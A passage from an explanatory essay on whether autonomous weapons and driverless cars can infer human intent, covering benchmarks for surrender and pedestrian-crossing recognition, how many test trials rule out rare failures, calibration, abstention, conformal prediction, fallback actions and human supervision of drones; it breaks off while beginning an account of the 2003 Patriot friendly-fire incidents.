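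*PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 1,000 questions about videos of people interacting, and timing was also the weakest skill there. Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 86 per cent across eight skills, but on questions about whether and when to respond, the best model was right only 67 per cent of the time. A vote among the eight commercial models was right on only 58 per cent of the timing questions, even though at least one of them had the right answer to 92 per cent. The vote did badly because models from different companies often chose the same wrong answer, which also makes a second model a poor substitute for an independent observer.

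*SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning about other minds with 532 clips from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, whose branching story records what would have happened if a character had acted differently. People still did better than Gemini 3 Pro. They answered 93 per cent of the questions about intentions correctly, against the model's 84 per cent, and 88 per cent of the questions about what would have happened otherwise, against 62 per cent. Newer models have since come out, so these gaps may have narrowed.

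A human baseline can be hard to interpret. *Social Signal Bench* (2026) combines the judgements of several raters into its reference answers, so a single trained rater can score below a leading model. The best of six leading general-purpose models scored 40.9 out of 100 at identifying social signals that occur together, but a low score may partly reflect how often people disagree about such signals.

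### Will the pedestrian cross?

The correct answer is clearer in crossing prediction, because the pedestrian either crosses or doesn't. Researchers mostly use two collections of dashboard-camera video. JAAD has 346 short clips from North America and Europe, and PIE has more than six hours from Toronto. In the usual test, which *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) follows, the software receives about half a second of video and predicts whether the pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later.

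Scores for predicting whether pedestrians will cross the road look less impressive when compared with those of a program that always gives the same answer. *ACIT* (2025) reports results on the part of the JAAD dataset that covers pedestrians with labelled behaviour. Most of them cross, so a program that always predicted crossing would usually be right. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) tests a newer system, ADAPT, on the full dataset, where most people do not cross and a program that always predicted this would usually be right.

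| Part of JAAD | Cross | Do not cross | Accuracy of one fixed answer | Accuracy of the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled behaviour | 495 | 191 | 72% ("will cross") | 70% (ACIT) |
| Everyone | 495 | 2,291 | 82% ("will not cross") | 91% (ADAPT) |

The fixed-answer figures are for each whole collection, and the test clips may have a somewhat different mix. Even so, 70 per cent accuracy is no evidence that the software understands anything about pedestrians. ADAPT clearly does better than a fixed answer, but it still misses 22 per cent of the pedestrians who cross, and about a quarter of its warnings are false.

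The usual test also covers only a short time ahead. Vinkestijn and You (2026), in *GLANCE-LT*, calculate that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from between 30 and 70 km/h. Of the 40 studies they reviewed, only 14 tested predictions more than two seconds ahead. Four seconds before the event, movement is a weak predictor, since 38 per cent of people who will cross are moving towards the road, against 30 per cent of those who won't. Head direction is more useful at that point, because 73 per cent of those who will cross are facing the road, against 37 per cent of those who won't. A test at four seconds therefore comes closer to measuring whether software can infer intent than a test at one second, which mostly measures whether it can detect a movement that has already begun.

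### Gestures, and people seen from above

Like people who surrender, people who make traffic gestures want to be understood. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) filmed one actor making gestures such as "stop", "reverse" and "follow", and asked three small vision-language models to name them. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39 on F1, a measure that falls with both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Descriptions written by licensed drivers scored 0.70.

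That study is weak evidence about current systems. It used only eight clips, all filmed against a white wall from within two metres, and its models were old by the standards of late 2026. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) also concludes that reading traffic gestures from video alone is not yet reliable enough for safety, but it relies on pilot evidence with very similar measurements, so it may not add much.

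Kim, Afroogh and Jiao (2026), in *SafeGesture*, tested recognising a gesture separately from knowing how to respond to it. They combined photographs of six hand gestures with eight written situations, such as a construction site with a moving crane or a hospital ward. A raised palm might be a greeting in one situation and an order to stop in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o named 98.4 per cent of the gestures correctly but chose the right safety response only 53.3 per cent of the time. A program that ignored the photograph and always gave the most common answer for the situation would have scored 58.3 per cent.

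When Kim and colleagues told the models in words which gesture the person was making, the models' choices hardly improved. Most of the errors therefore came after recognition. A weapon with the same fault could report "arms raised" and still fire. A test that only required the models to name the gesture would have missed this problem. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do much better.

Drones often film people from far away and at a steep angle, which hides faces and makes bodies look shorter. The best-known collection of such footage is *UAV-Human* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021), with more than 67,000 video sequences of 119 people performing 155 kinds of action by day and night. But the people were following instructions, and a label such as "waving" does not explain why someone waves.

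None of the benchmarks described here includes surrender as a task. Armies may have their own unpublished tests. The closest public evidence concerns traffic signals, hand gestures and everyday social scenes, all of which differ from surrender in ways that could change the result.

### Why a good score may not carry over

A model can get the right answer for the wrong reason. Hu and colleagues gave one model only the text of their questions and no video, and it still scored 64 per cent, compared with 77 per cent with the full input. It could presumably rule out some answers because they sounded inappropriate. A drone doesn't get such hints, because it isn't given a list of plausible answers to choose from.

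A contrast set is a group of test items that differ slightly but have different answers. *IntentQA* (2026) uses five such sets to expose bias in tests of intention. A set about surrender might pair a video of a man raising his arms after dropping a rifle with one of the same man making the same movement while stretching. Software that relied on raised arms alone would get one wrong.

Models may also have been trained on the test material. Huang and colleagues renamed the characters in their game because players have published many guides to it online. Benchmarks built from public videos carry a similar risk, and keeping the test set secret reduces it.

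A harder problem is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. Vinkestijn and You trained several existing methods on PIE and tested them on JAAD, predicting four seconds ahead. Most did worse than chance, which is an AUC of 0.5. The best reached 0.56, and the researchers' own method reached 0.63. They had to estimate the car's speed from the JAAD video, which may explain part of the drop. A move from Toronto to a battlefield would be a far larger change than the one between these two collections, which both show ordinary pedestrians filmed from a car in daily traffic.

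Some people hardly appear in the tests. *TrajFusionNet+* notes that all of PIE was filmed in clear weather. It was filmed in Toronto, where few people on the street wear body armour or camouflage. The 245 people who judged videos for Garcia and Isik had a mean age of 19.5 and were recruited through an American university's research platform. People elsewhere might group the same scenes differently. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) found that most benchmarks concentrate on adults in conversation. In videos of young children, current models recognised the setting well but were much worse at recognising what the children were doing and how they were relating to others. A machine's scores on adults are therefore a poor guide to how it would read the child crouching at a roadside.

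Acting is another source of error. Actors know which gesture to make and usually make it clearly, facing the camera, but a frightened soldier may raise only one arm because the other is broken. The acted panic videos described earlier had the same weakness.

An enemy can also change its behaviour after the test. A fixed benchmark records what people did before anyone tried to defeat the system, and publishing it may show an enemy what the software is built to detect. Testers can reduce this problem by having a separate team try to fool the machine and repeating the test as tactics change, but they cannot test against a trick that nobody has thought of.

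### How many trials are enough?

Even a realistic test has to be large if it is to rule out rare failures. Suppose a machine wrongly fires on a surrendering person with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

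(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result, which statisticians call the rule of three, gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no failures.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
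| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

In the earlier invented example, troops who took every reasonable care wrongly shot 30 out of 1,000 people who surrendered. A machine could show that it was probably no worse with 100 perfect trials. Showing that it was close to perfect would take tens of thousands. By contrast, a perfect score on the eight clips that Bossen and colleagues used would still be compatible with a failure rate of 31 per cent. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few trials, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

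A machine also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 1,000 trials has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, while one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations the machine will meet. Playing the same video 3,000 times amounts to one trial if the software always gives the same output for it. Kim and colleagues used 4,800 test items, but these covered only 48 combinations of gesture and situation, each with 100 photographs that shared one correct answer. They therefore calculated their margins of error from the 48 combinations.

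The same thing happens with people. Suppose 100 actors each surrender 30 times, and the machine recognises all 3,000 attempts. If it would have recognised any given actor either every time or never, the test contains only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Usually the attempts are only partly alike, and a common approximation is:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

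Here m is the number of attempts per actor, and r is the correlation between the results of two attempts by the same actor. With r = 0.5, the 3,000 attempts count as about 194 independent attempts, which gives an upper bound of roughly 1.5 per cent.

Simulation has this problem on a larger scale. A simulator can generate a million surrenders overnight, with different weather, lighting and camera angles, but the same few designers decided how the simulated soldiers move. If none of them thought of a man waving a bedsheet, no run will include one. Simulation is still a good way to find failures, because even one can reveal a real fault, but a perfect record is much weaker evidence that the system has no faults.

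Averages can also hide a group that the machine always gets wrong. If one surrendering person in 1,000 waves a green cloth, there is a 5 per cent chance that 3,000 randomly chosen trials will include nobody who does, and the machine that shoots everyone who waves a green cloth will then pass with a perfect record. Testers who suspect such a weakness have to test the group separately. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent in each of ten groups takes about 300 trials per group without a failure.

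After engineers repair a failure, they need to test the system with new people and new scenes. They cannot run the same trials again and count the new result as a perfect record, because they now know what is in the test. After a major software update, they may need to start again.

### What do existing assessments require?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the use of each new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances, but it does not prescribe a test. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, concludes that using an autonomous weapon would most likely be unlawful if nobody could sufficiently foresee its behaviour and effects. If the weapon will operate where soldiers may surrender, this seems to require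 evidence of how it responds when they do. An anti-submarine weapon would require much less evidence of how it responds to people.

Boulanin and colleagues also describe a disagreement that no test can settle. Some states and experts think the law of war governs only the effects of an attack, so a machine that reliably produced lawful effects would be acceptable. Others think the law also requires people to make certain judgements themselves, so leaving those judgements to a machine would be unlawful even if it scored perfectly on every test.

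The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of fixed benchmarks. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the directive sets no specific test for recognising surrender or civilian status, and no maximum error rate, so much depends on what the testers decide to include.

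ASIMOV, a programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aims to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous system could handle it. It could eventually produce useful tests of how well machines understand people, but as a research programme it imposes no requirements on weapons.

Road safety has more detailed standards. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when software misinterprets what the sensors detect. In the Uber crash, for example, the sensors worked and the software behaved as designed. Developers following the standard look for both known and unknown dangerous situations. If misreading a pedestrian could cause a crash, they need evidence about that risk, but the standard does not specify how accurately a car must infer intentions.

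UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an autonomous product is acceptably safe. The standard has a section on interaction with people, so a manufacturer can't leave pedestrians out of the argument. It comes closest to requiring evidence that a product understands people, but the manufacturer chooses the evidence and the standard sets no pass mark. A car could satisfy it by slowing down near everyone, without inferring what each person wants.

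### A test for surrender

An adequate test of surrender recognition would check whether the weapon's software outputs "surrender" and also use a simulated shot to measure what the whole weapon does.

Participants should work out for themselves how to surrender, without a list of gestures. Testers could tell them only that they want to surrender to the machine in front of them. Participants should come from several countries and include former soldiers, people with injuries or missing limbs, and groups in which only some members give up. Some should be half hidden by walls or smoke, and some should appear only on a thermal camera. A panel of soldiers and lawyers would watch the recordings and decide which attempts clearly expressed an intention to surrender, since that is what Article 41 protects. Attempts the panel considered unclear would still be worth recording, because they show what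 a soldier might wrongly expect a machine to understand.

Other scenes would check whether the weapon was responding to the meaning of the behaviour or only to its appearance.

| Scene | Correct response | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier surrenders in an improvised way | Hold fire | Reliance on a short list of gestures |
| A fighter raises his arms to throw a grenade | Do not treat it as surrender | Reliance on raised arms |
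| A soldier gives up after the attack has begun | Break off if still possible | Recognition that comes too late or has no effect |
| A soldier who has surrendered lowers his tired arms | Continue to hold fire | Forgetting what happened earlier |
| A man raises his hands, then picks up a rifle and aims | Stop treating him as protected | Failure to notice a hostile act |

At each moment in the test, the weapon should receive only what its sensors would have recorded by then. *RSC-GestureNet* (2026) sets the same requirement for software that reads police hand signals, because a car cannot use frames it has not yet recorded. Testers should measure the delay between the panel judging the surrender clear and the weapon committing to hold fire. They should also run the test on the drone's own computer, since a larger model in a data centre might do much better.

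Soldiers should judge the same scenes as the weapon, from the same video and within the same time limit. A second group should see the scenes as an infantryman on the spot would, because an army can sometimes send a person instead of a drone. The results should list missed surrenders and false alarms separately, for each group of people and each type of scene. Another team that fully understands how the weapon works should try to make it shoot people who are surrendering and spare people who are still fighting.

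To support a claim that the weapon misses fewer than one clear surrender in 1,000, an army would have to test it on about 3,000 different people surrendering, without a single miss, in conditions like those where it intends to use the weapon. That would be expensive, though probably not compared with developing a weapon. An army that could afford to test only 300 people could claim only that the weapon misses fewer than one in 100, even if it missed none of them.

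No volunteer will be as frightened as someone who expects to die, so testers should also use recordings of real surrenders, such as those filmed by Ukrainian drones. Most of these recordings show successful surrenders. The most useful recordings would show people whom a drone operator failed to understand, but armies have little reason to release those.

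## Can a machine be built to hold back when it does not understand?

Even if a weapon's software has never encountered a man surrendering with a bedsheet, the weapon could avoid shooting him by holding fire whenever it cannot identify what someone is doing. Engineers call this abstention, which means that a system does not decide or act when it is too uncertain. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1957. Usually the undecided case goes to a human expert or a more powerful model, or the system collects more data. A drone that has lost contact with its operators can only collect more data, and may have just a second or two to do so.

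### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that the law protects the person a weapon is observing, whether as a civilian or as someone who is surrendering or wounded. If the weapon fires, the expected cost is p × C_wrong, where C_wrong is the cost of attacking a protected person. If it holds fire, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of letting a fighter go. Firing has the lower expected cost only if:

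p < C_miss / (C_miss + C_wrong)

If wrongly firing is 100 times worse than wrongly holding fire, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If it is 1,000 times worse, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent.

These thresholds are hard to meet. In the earlier example of a town of 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters, anyone whom the 95 per cent accurate software flagged as a fighter had a 72 per cent chance of being a civilian. If a second independent test also flagged them, that chance would fall to 12 per cent, and a third would bring it below 1 per cent. On the front line with 980 soldiers and 20 civilians, the chance was about 0.1 per cent after one test. The weapon could fire there under the 1 per cent rule, but only if it had also almost ruled out that the target was surrendering or injured.

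For a car, "acting" means keeping its speed, and p is the probability that a pedestrian will step into the road. Braking unnecessarily does far less harm than hitting someone, so the threshold is very low. A well-designed car will therefore slow down for many people who do not step into the road, such as those waiting for a bus.

### Is a life a cost like any other?

Under the formula, a large enough benefit can outweigh the death of a protected person. One objection is that a right to life should not be traded in this way. The objection is strongest when C_miss is large. Suppose an attacker at the checkpoint would kill 50 people, and the designer gives every death the same weight. The threshold then rises to 98 per cent. The running man who ignored the order to stop was about 96 per cent likely to be fleeing, which is below the threshold, so the rule would recommend shooting him.

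The law of war supports the opposite conclusion. Under the ICRC's guidance, urgency and danger can lower the certainty an attacker needs, but even then it is hard to read Article 50 as permitting an attack on someone who is 96 per cent likely to be a civilian.

A designer could raise C_wrong until the formula gave an acceptable answer, but C_wrong would then reflect the answer the designer had already chosen instead of measuring harm. A right that forbade any risk of killing a protected person would rule out almost every shot in a war, and driving too. A compromise is to set a maximum for p that no military benefit can raise, and to weigh harms against benefits only below it. That would protect the running man, but someone must still choose the maximum, and choosing any value above zero means accepting that some protected people will die.

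### When the stated probability is wrong

The rule also depends on good calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a system estimates p at 0.5 per cent for a group of people when the true figure is 5 per cent. It fires because its estimate is below the threshold of 1 per cent. If it fires on 1,000 such people, it kills 50 protected people instead of the 5 its estimates implied. If a missed fighter counts as a loss of 1 and a protected person killed as a loss of 100, firing on all of them gives a total loss of 5,000, compared with 950 for holding back.

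Errors of this kind are hard to find because they involve small probabilities. By the rule of three, testers would have to check about 300 people given the 0.5 per cent score, and find that none were protected, to show that the true rate was below 1 per cent.

An average calibration figure can hide the problem. *CoSel* (2026), which describes a system for self-driving cars, checked the system's risk forecasts in a simulator by testing 15 possible paths at each moment against the recorded movements of other road users. The forecasts were wrong by about 7 percentage points on average. Many were too high. With help from roadside sensors, for example, a predicted risk of 65 per cent corresponded to an actual risk of 46 per cent. But when the car relied on its own sensors, 7.1 per cent of the paths with a predicted risk of zero led to a collision, and a car following the cost rule would treat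 those paths as safe.

A common repair is temperature scaling, which divides the software's raw scores by a constant fitted on separate data. Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, applied it to software that predicts whether pedestrians intend to cross. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (lower is better), fell from 0.214 to 0.188 on the larger of two video collections and stayed at 0.093 on the smaller. A single constant can make a system less confident overall, but it cannot fix a system that overstates moderate risks and misses some risks completely.

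### Detecting the unfamiliar

Software can also measure how far a new situation is from its training data. Ashayer and colleagues did this with the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much the training examples vary. A scene of a woman on a marked crossing in front of a stopped car scored about 11, while a crowded street with 12 vehicles and 4 pedestrians scored about 2,330.

When the software abstained on the riskiest 20 per cent of cases by this measure, its accuracy rose from 88.8 to 93.5 per cent on the smaller collection and from 70.8 to 75.2 per cent on the larger. If it never abstained, it would misjudge 292 of every 1,000 pedestrians in the larger collection. Abstaining on the riskiest 200 would avoid about 94 of those mistakes and leave 198, but it would also give up 106 correct answers. The software relied partly on descriptions written by people, which a moving car would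 not have.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs could help with the bedsheet but would help less with the man who may be surrendering or stretching, because he may look much like people in the training images. His case is difficult because several explanations fit what he is doing.

A general-purpose vision-language model could in principle detect either problem and decline to answer. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested this in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, using questions about exam pictures and documents. They made about half of the questions unanswerable, for instance by masking the evidence. The table gives their results for the exam questions.

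| Setup | Declined unanswerable questions | Answered the others correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, standard prompt | 5% | 68% |
| GPT-5, warned about wrong answers | 37% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 1% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, warned about wrong answers | 42% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a second AI step checking each answer | 83% | 38% |

The models tended to decline to answer when evidence was missing, but tried to interpret evidence that was degraded or contradictory. This is a concern for drones, because smoke can degrade what they see. Newer models have since replaced the two tested, but the AIRIS test found a similar fault in Gemini 3.7 Flash, which often named an intention before there was enough evidence.

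### Sets of answers, and robots that ask

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The set contains the right answer at a rate the designer chooses, called the coverage rate.

Suppose testers want 90 per cent coverage and have 99 videos of people raising their arms, with the right explanation for each. They score each video by subtracting the software's confidence in the right answer from 1, so a high score means the software did badly. They then find the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set for any new person will include every answer in which the software has a confidence of at least 0.2. If the software rates a man as 50 per cent likely to be surrendering, 30 per cent calling for help, 15 per cent stretching and 5 per cent throwing something, the set is "surrendering" and "calling for help".

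This works because the new man's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99, provided he comes from the same population. His score therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. The software does not have to be well calibrated for this to hold, but worse software will produce larger sets.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied this method to robots that use a language model to plan in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In their system, KnowNo, the model proposes four possible next steps, and a fifth option is added for anything not listed. If the method narrows these options to a single step, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person. For example, if there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, a robot told to put "the bowl" in a microwave should ask which one.

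| Task | Target | Correct plans without help | Correct plans with KnowNo | Trials in which KnowNo asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food by a person's preferences | 75% | 41% | 76% | 92% |
| Picking up and disposing of things in a kitchen | 85% | 62% | 87% | 67% |

KnowNo met both targets with a calibration set of about 400 examples. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which did worse on the kitchen tasks, the system still met the target but asked for help 86 per cent of the time. The guarantee covers only the plan. The robot completed 76 per cent of the kitchen tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee also assumes that the scene description is accurate and that the person answers correctly, which the remote assistant who misread the school bus did not do.

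A drone with no person to consult would have to hold back whenever KnowNo would call for human help. In the sorting task, that would have meant doing nothing, or stopping partway, in 92 per cent of trials.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tuned the language model to produce smaller sets, which made the robot ask for help less often. *CPNav* (2026) applied conformal prediction to a robot's choice of where to go while searching for an object.

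*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) deals with a problem that KnowNo does not address, that the robot may be unable to do what the person wants. A robot arm predicts the results of ten possible movements and describes them in words. A vision-language model then selects a set of options from these movements and "none of the above". If the set contains only one movement, the robot makes it. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", a person takes over and shows the robot what to do.

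In ambiguous cases, such as "move the cup to a bin" when there were two bins, this raised the success rate by 15 per cent over a version that never asked. Prompting the model to reason step by step made it ask nearly every time, because it then classed almost everything as ambiguous. It did better when it first listed what the person might want and then judged each movement against those possibilities, much as inverse planning does. The tests used only 40 samples per task and a coverage target of 85 per cent, which is far too low for a weapon.

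Higher targets need more calibration examples. A 99 per cent target needs at least 99 and a 99.9 per cent target at least 999, because with fewer the prediction set must include every possible answer.

Coverage is also an average over everyone, so it can be high overall but low for a rare group. If one person in 100 with raised arms is surrendering, software could leave "surrendering" out of the set for every person who is surrendering and still achieve 99 per cent coverage. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates this weakness with medical images. Designers can calibrate each category separately, but then they need enough examples of real surrenders.

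### Why the guarantee weakens in use

The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration examples, and distribution shift breaks that assumption. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes a simple case in which difficult examples become more common. Suppose 90 per cent of the calibration videos are clear and 10 per cent are smoky. If the prediction sets contain the right answer for 95 per cent of clear videos but only 45 per cent of smoky ones, overall coverage is 90 per cent. In a battle where half the videos are smoky, coverage falls to 70 per cent.

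Real shifts can do more damage. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, examined eight prediction tasks from a company supply chain before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 in another. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks but could not predict which would fail. The worst failures were in models that relied heavily on a single feature, though one such model lost almost no coverage. A surrender detector that relied mainly on white cloth might have the same weakness, although supply chains differ from human behaviour.

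A further problem is that people react to the machine. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a pedestrian who moves away from a car. The car predicts a region in which the pedestrian will stay and uses it to plan its route. But a new route changes how the pedestrian moves, so the calibration made for the old route no longer applies. With standard methods, the share of pedestrian paths that stayed inside the region fell to almost zero, against a target of 90 per cent.

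Their solution starts with a large safety margin and recalibrates after each round of driving. Before the car changes its behaviour, the system adds an allowance for how much the pedestrian might change in response:

new margin = latest calibrated margin + β × change in the car's behaviour

Here β is a limit on how strongly people react. This kept coverage at the target while the margin shrank, but it assumes that a small change in the car's behaviour causes only a small change in the pedestrian's. A frightened person might stand still while a drone descends from 30 metres to 11, then bolt when it reaches 10.

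Other methods offer weaker guarantees. The method in Binny (2025), *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrates repeatedly, and it improved success rates by up to 9.6 per cent in simulations with two or three moving agents. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that some of these methods guarantee only that the calibration will eventually settle, or that coverage will be right on average over a long period. A weapon whose coverage is right on average could still fail throughout one battle.

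### Looking again before acting

When a system is unsure, it can try to learn more before it decides. The simplest way for a car to do this is to slow down. Halving its speed from 60 to 30 km/h doubles the time it takes to reach a pedestrian and cuts its braking distance to about a quarter. A quadcopter can hover, though this uses battery power and exposes it to enemy fire. A missile in its final second can neither slow down nor hover.

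A different viewpoint can reveal what an obstacle hides. In *CoSel*, 7.1 per cent of supposedly risk-free paths led to a collision. Adding roadside sensors reduced that share to 2.9 per cent, and adding all other sources, including other vehicles' plans, reduced it to 2.4 per cent. A second drone could similarly check whether a man with one raised hand is holding a grenade in the other, but it could not see whether he belongs to an armed group.

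A weapon can also give a warning and watch what happens. Additional Protocol I requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Assuming that 90 per cent of attackers and 30 per cent of people fleeing ignore an order to stop, the running man's failure to stop raised the probability that he was attacking from 1.5 to only about 4 per cent. Stopping would have lowered it to about 0.2 per cent. In this example, the warning is much more useful for clearing an innocent person than for identifying an attacker.

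The system must still allow for people who cannot hear or understand the order, or who freeze or run because of it. An attacker who knows that stopping makes him look harmless can stop too, and move again when the weapon turns away.

Cars can give signals that make people's behaviour easier to predict. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, placed 40 volunteers in virtual traffic as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. In some trials, the automated cars had a light band that pulsed when they were giving way. With the light, participants felt safer, trusted the cars more and found the situation less mentally demanding. The study focused on cars that gave way, so the results do not show what happens if someone relies on a wrong signal.

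Such a light also gives no information about other traffic. In the pedestrian trials, the automated car stopped in the nearer lane while cars in the far lane kept going. A pedestrian who took the light as permission to cross the whole road could walk in front of a car in the far lane. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) reports that, in tests, signals helped some pedestrians interact with the car but may also have distracted them.

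### When holding back does harm

A fallback action is what a system does when it cannot continue normally. Stopping can block an ambulance, even though it seems the obvious fallback for a driverless car that cannot interpret its surroundings. NHTSA (2026) told developers in a letter on 8 July that driverless cars had repeatedly driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that such scenes are rare exceptions.

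Texas now requires licences and emergency response plans for robotaxis (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). California will penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026), but that limit is too long for a patient who may have only minutes to live.

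Pulling over is not always safer. The Cruise taxi did so with a woman trapped underneath and dragged her. Every fallback requires the machine to recognise something, so it still needs to understand the scene when it holds back.

| Fallback action | Harm it can cause | What the machine must still recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops in its lane | Blocks an ambulance or fire engine | An emergency vehicle or scene |
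| Car pulls over | Hits or drags someone nearby | Where people are, including any it can no longer see |
| Drone holds fire and keeps watching | Exposes nearby troops, runs down its battery | A hostile act |
| Drone breaks off and leaves | Lets a fighter attack later, may crash with a live warhead | A safe route and a safe place to land |

The best fallback for a car differs from the best one for a weapon because the harm comes from different sources. A moving car endangers people whatever its purpose, so slowing down usually makes it safer for a pedestrian in front of it. Once stopped, it mainly endangers people who need the space it occupies, and it may have to move again. A good fallback for a car is therefore to slow down early, stop where others can pass, and keep checking whether it needs to move.

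A weapon endangers the person it is watching mainly by attacking, so holding fire protects that person almost completely. But it can endanger others, such as soldiers whom a spared fighter may shoot. Those soldiers may also have planned their movements around the attack, so a drone that breaks off without alerting them can leave them in the open. Holding fire is especially dangerous when a ship's gun faces an incoming missile, because waiting could sink the ship. But a missile has nobody aboard who could surrender, so p is close to zero if the software identifies the target as a missile with high confidence.

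Opponents can also exploit a weapon's fallback of holding fire. Making a self-driving car stop can delay its passengers, but a fighter who knows how to make a weapon hold fire can survive and attack later. He might feign surrender, which can be perfidy, or behave so strangely that the software classes him as unfamiliar. The weapon should therefore hold fire but keep watching for a hostile act, rather than treat him as permanently protected. A single drone can do this only until its battery runs low, so a group of fighters may be able to outlast it.

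A weapon that abstains properly may hardly ever fire in a place like the town with 20 fighters. Its owners could make it fire more often by improving its sensors or software, or they could do so in seconds by lowering C_wrong.

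## Can human supervision or limits on use make up for what the machine cannot read?

An army whose weapon keeps holding fire could pass the undecided cases to a person, or use the weapon only where such cases are rare, instead of making it less cautious. Armies and robotaxi companies already do some of both.

### Approval, veto and control before launch

A person can supervise a machine by approving each action before it happens, or by watching and vetoing the ones that look wrong. A person can also control the machine only before launch, by choosing the target profile, the area and the duration. A weapon that needs approval for every attack isn't autonomous in the sense used here, but the person approving the attacks may rely on its software just as heavily.

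These arrangements differ most when the supervisor does nothing. Suppose a drone finds the man with his arms up while its supervisor is looking at another screen.

| Supervision | If the supervisor does nothing | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The drone holds fire | It holds fire, unless its designers let it continue alone |
| Veto | The drone attacks | It attacks, unless its designers made firing depend on a live connection |
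| Control before launch | The drone attacks | Nothing changes |

Requiring human approval is the safest of these options for the man, but an enemy can stop every attack that needs approval by jamming the connection. That gives armies a strong reason to let the drone continue on its own, as the drones near Bakhmut reportedly did.

The supervisor also needs time to veto an attack. If the drone dives from 300 metres at 30 metres a second, it hits the man ten seconds later. Delays in the video and in the command to stop might take one second, and the supervisor might need six to understand the scene, which leaves three. If a second drone under the same supervisor starts its dive at the same moment, the supervisor has only those three seconds to understand a scene that might also need six. One person may therefore be able to monitor 20 drones on patrol but not to supervise two attacks at once.

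More staff and better radio links can reduce these problems. A harder problem arises when the supervisor sees only what the machine has selected. If a drone refers only low-confidence cases to the supervisor, the supervisor never sees the cases it gets wrong with high confidence. Even when the drone does refer a case, a close-up of a man holding a long object may leave out the sheep behind him.

Even a careful reviewer with good information can leave many errors in place. In the earlier example of a town of 1,000 people, the software flagged 19 fighters and 49 civilians. Suppose a reviewer correctly rejects 80 per cent of the civilians and wrongly rejects 20 per cent of the fighters. About 15 fighters and 10 civilians remain, so about 40 per cent of the people still flagged after review are civilians.

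### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot air-defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

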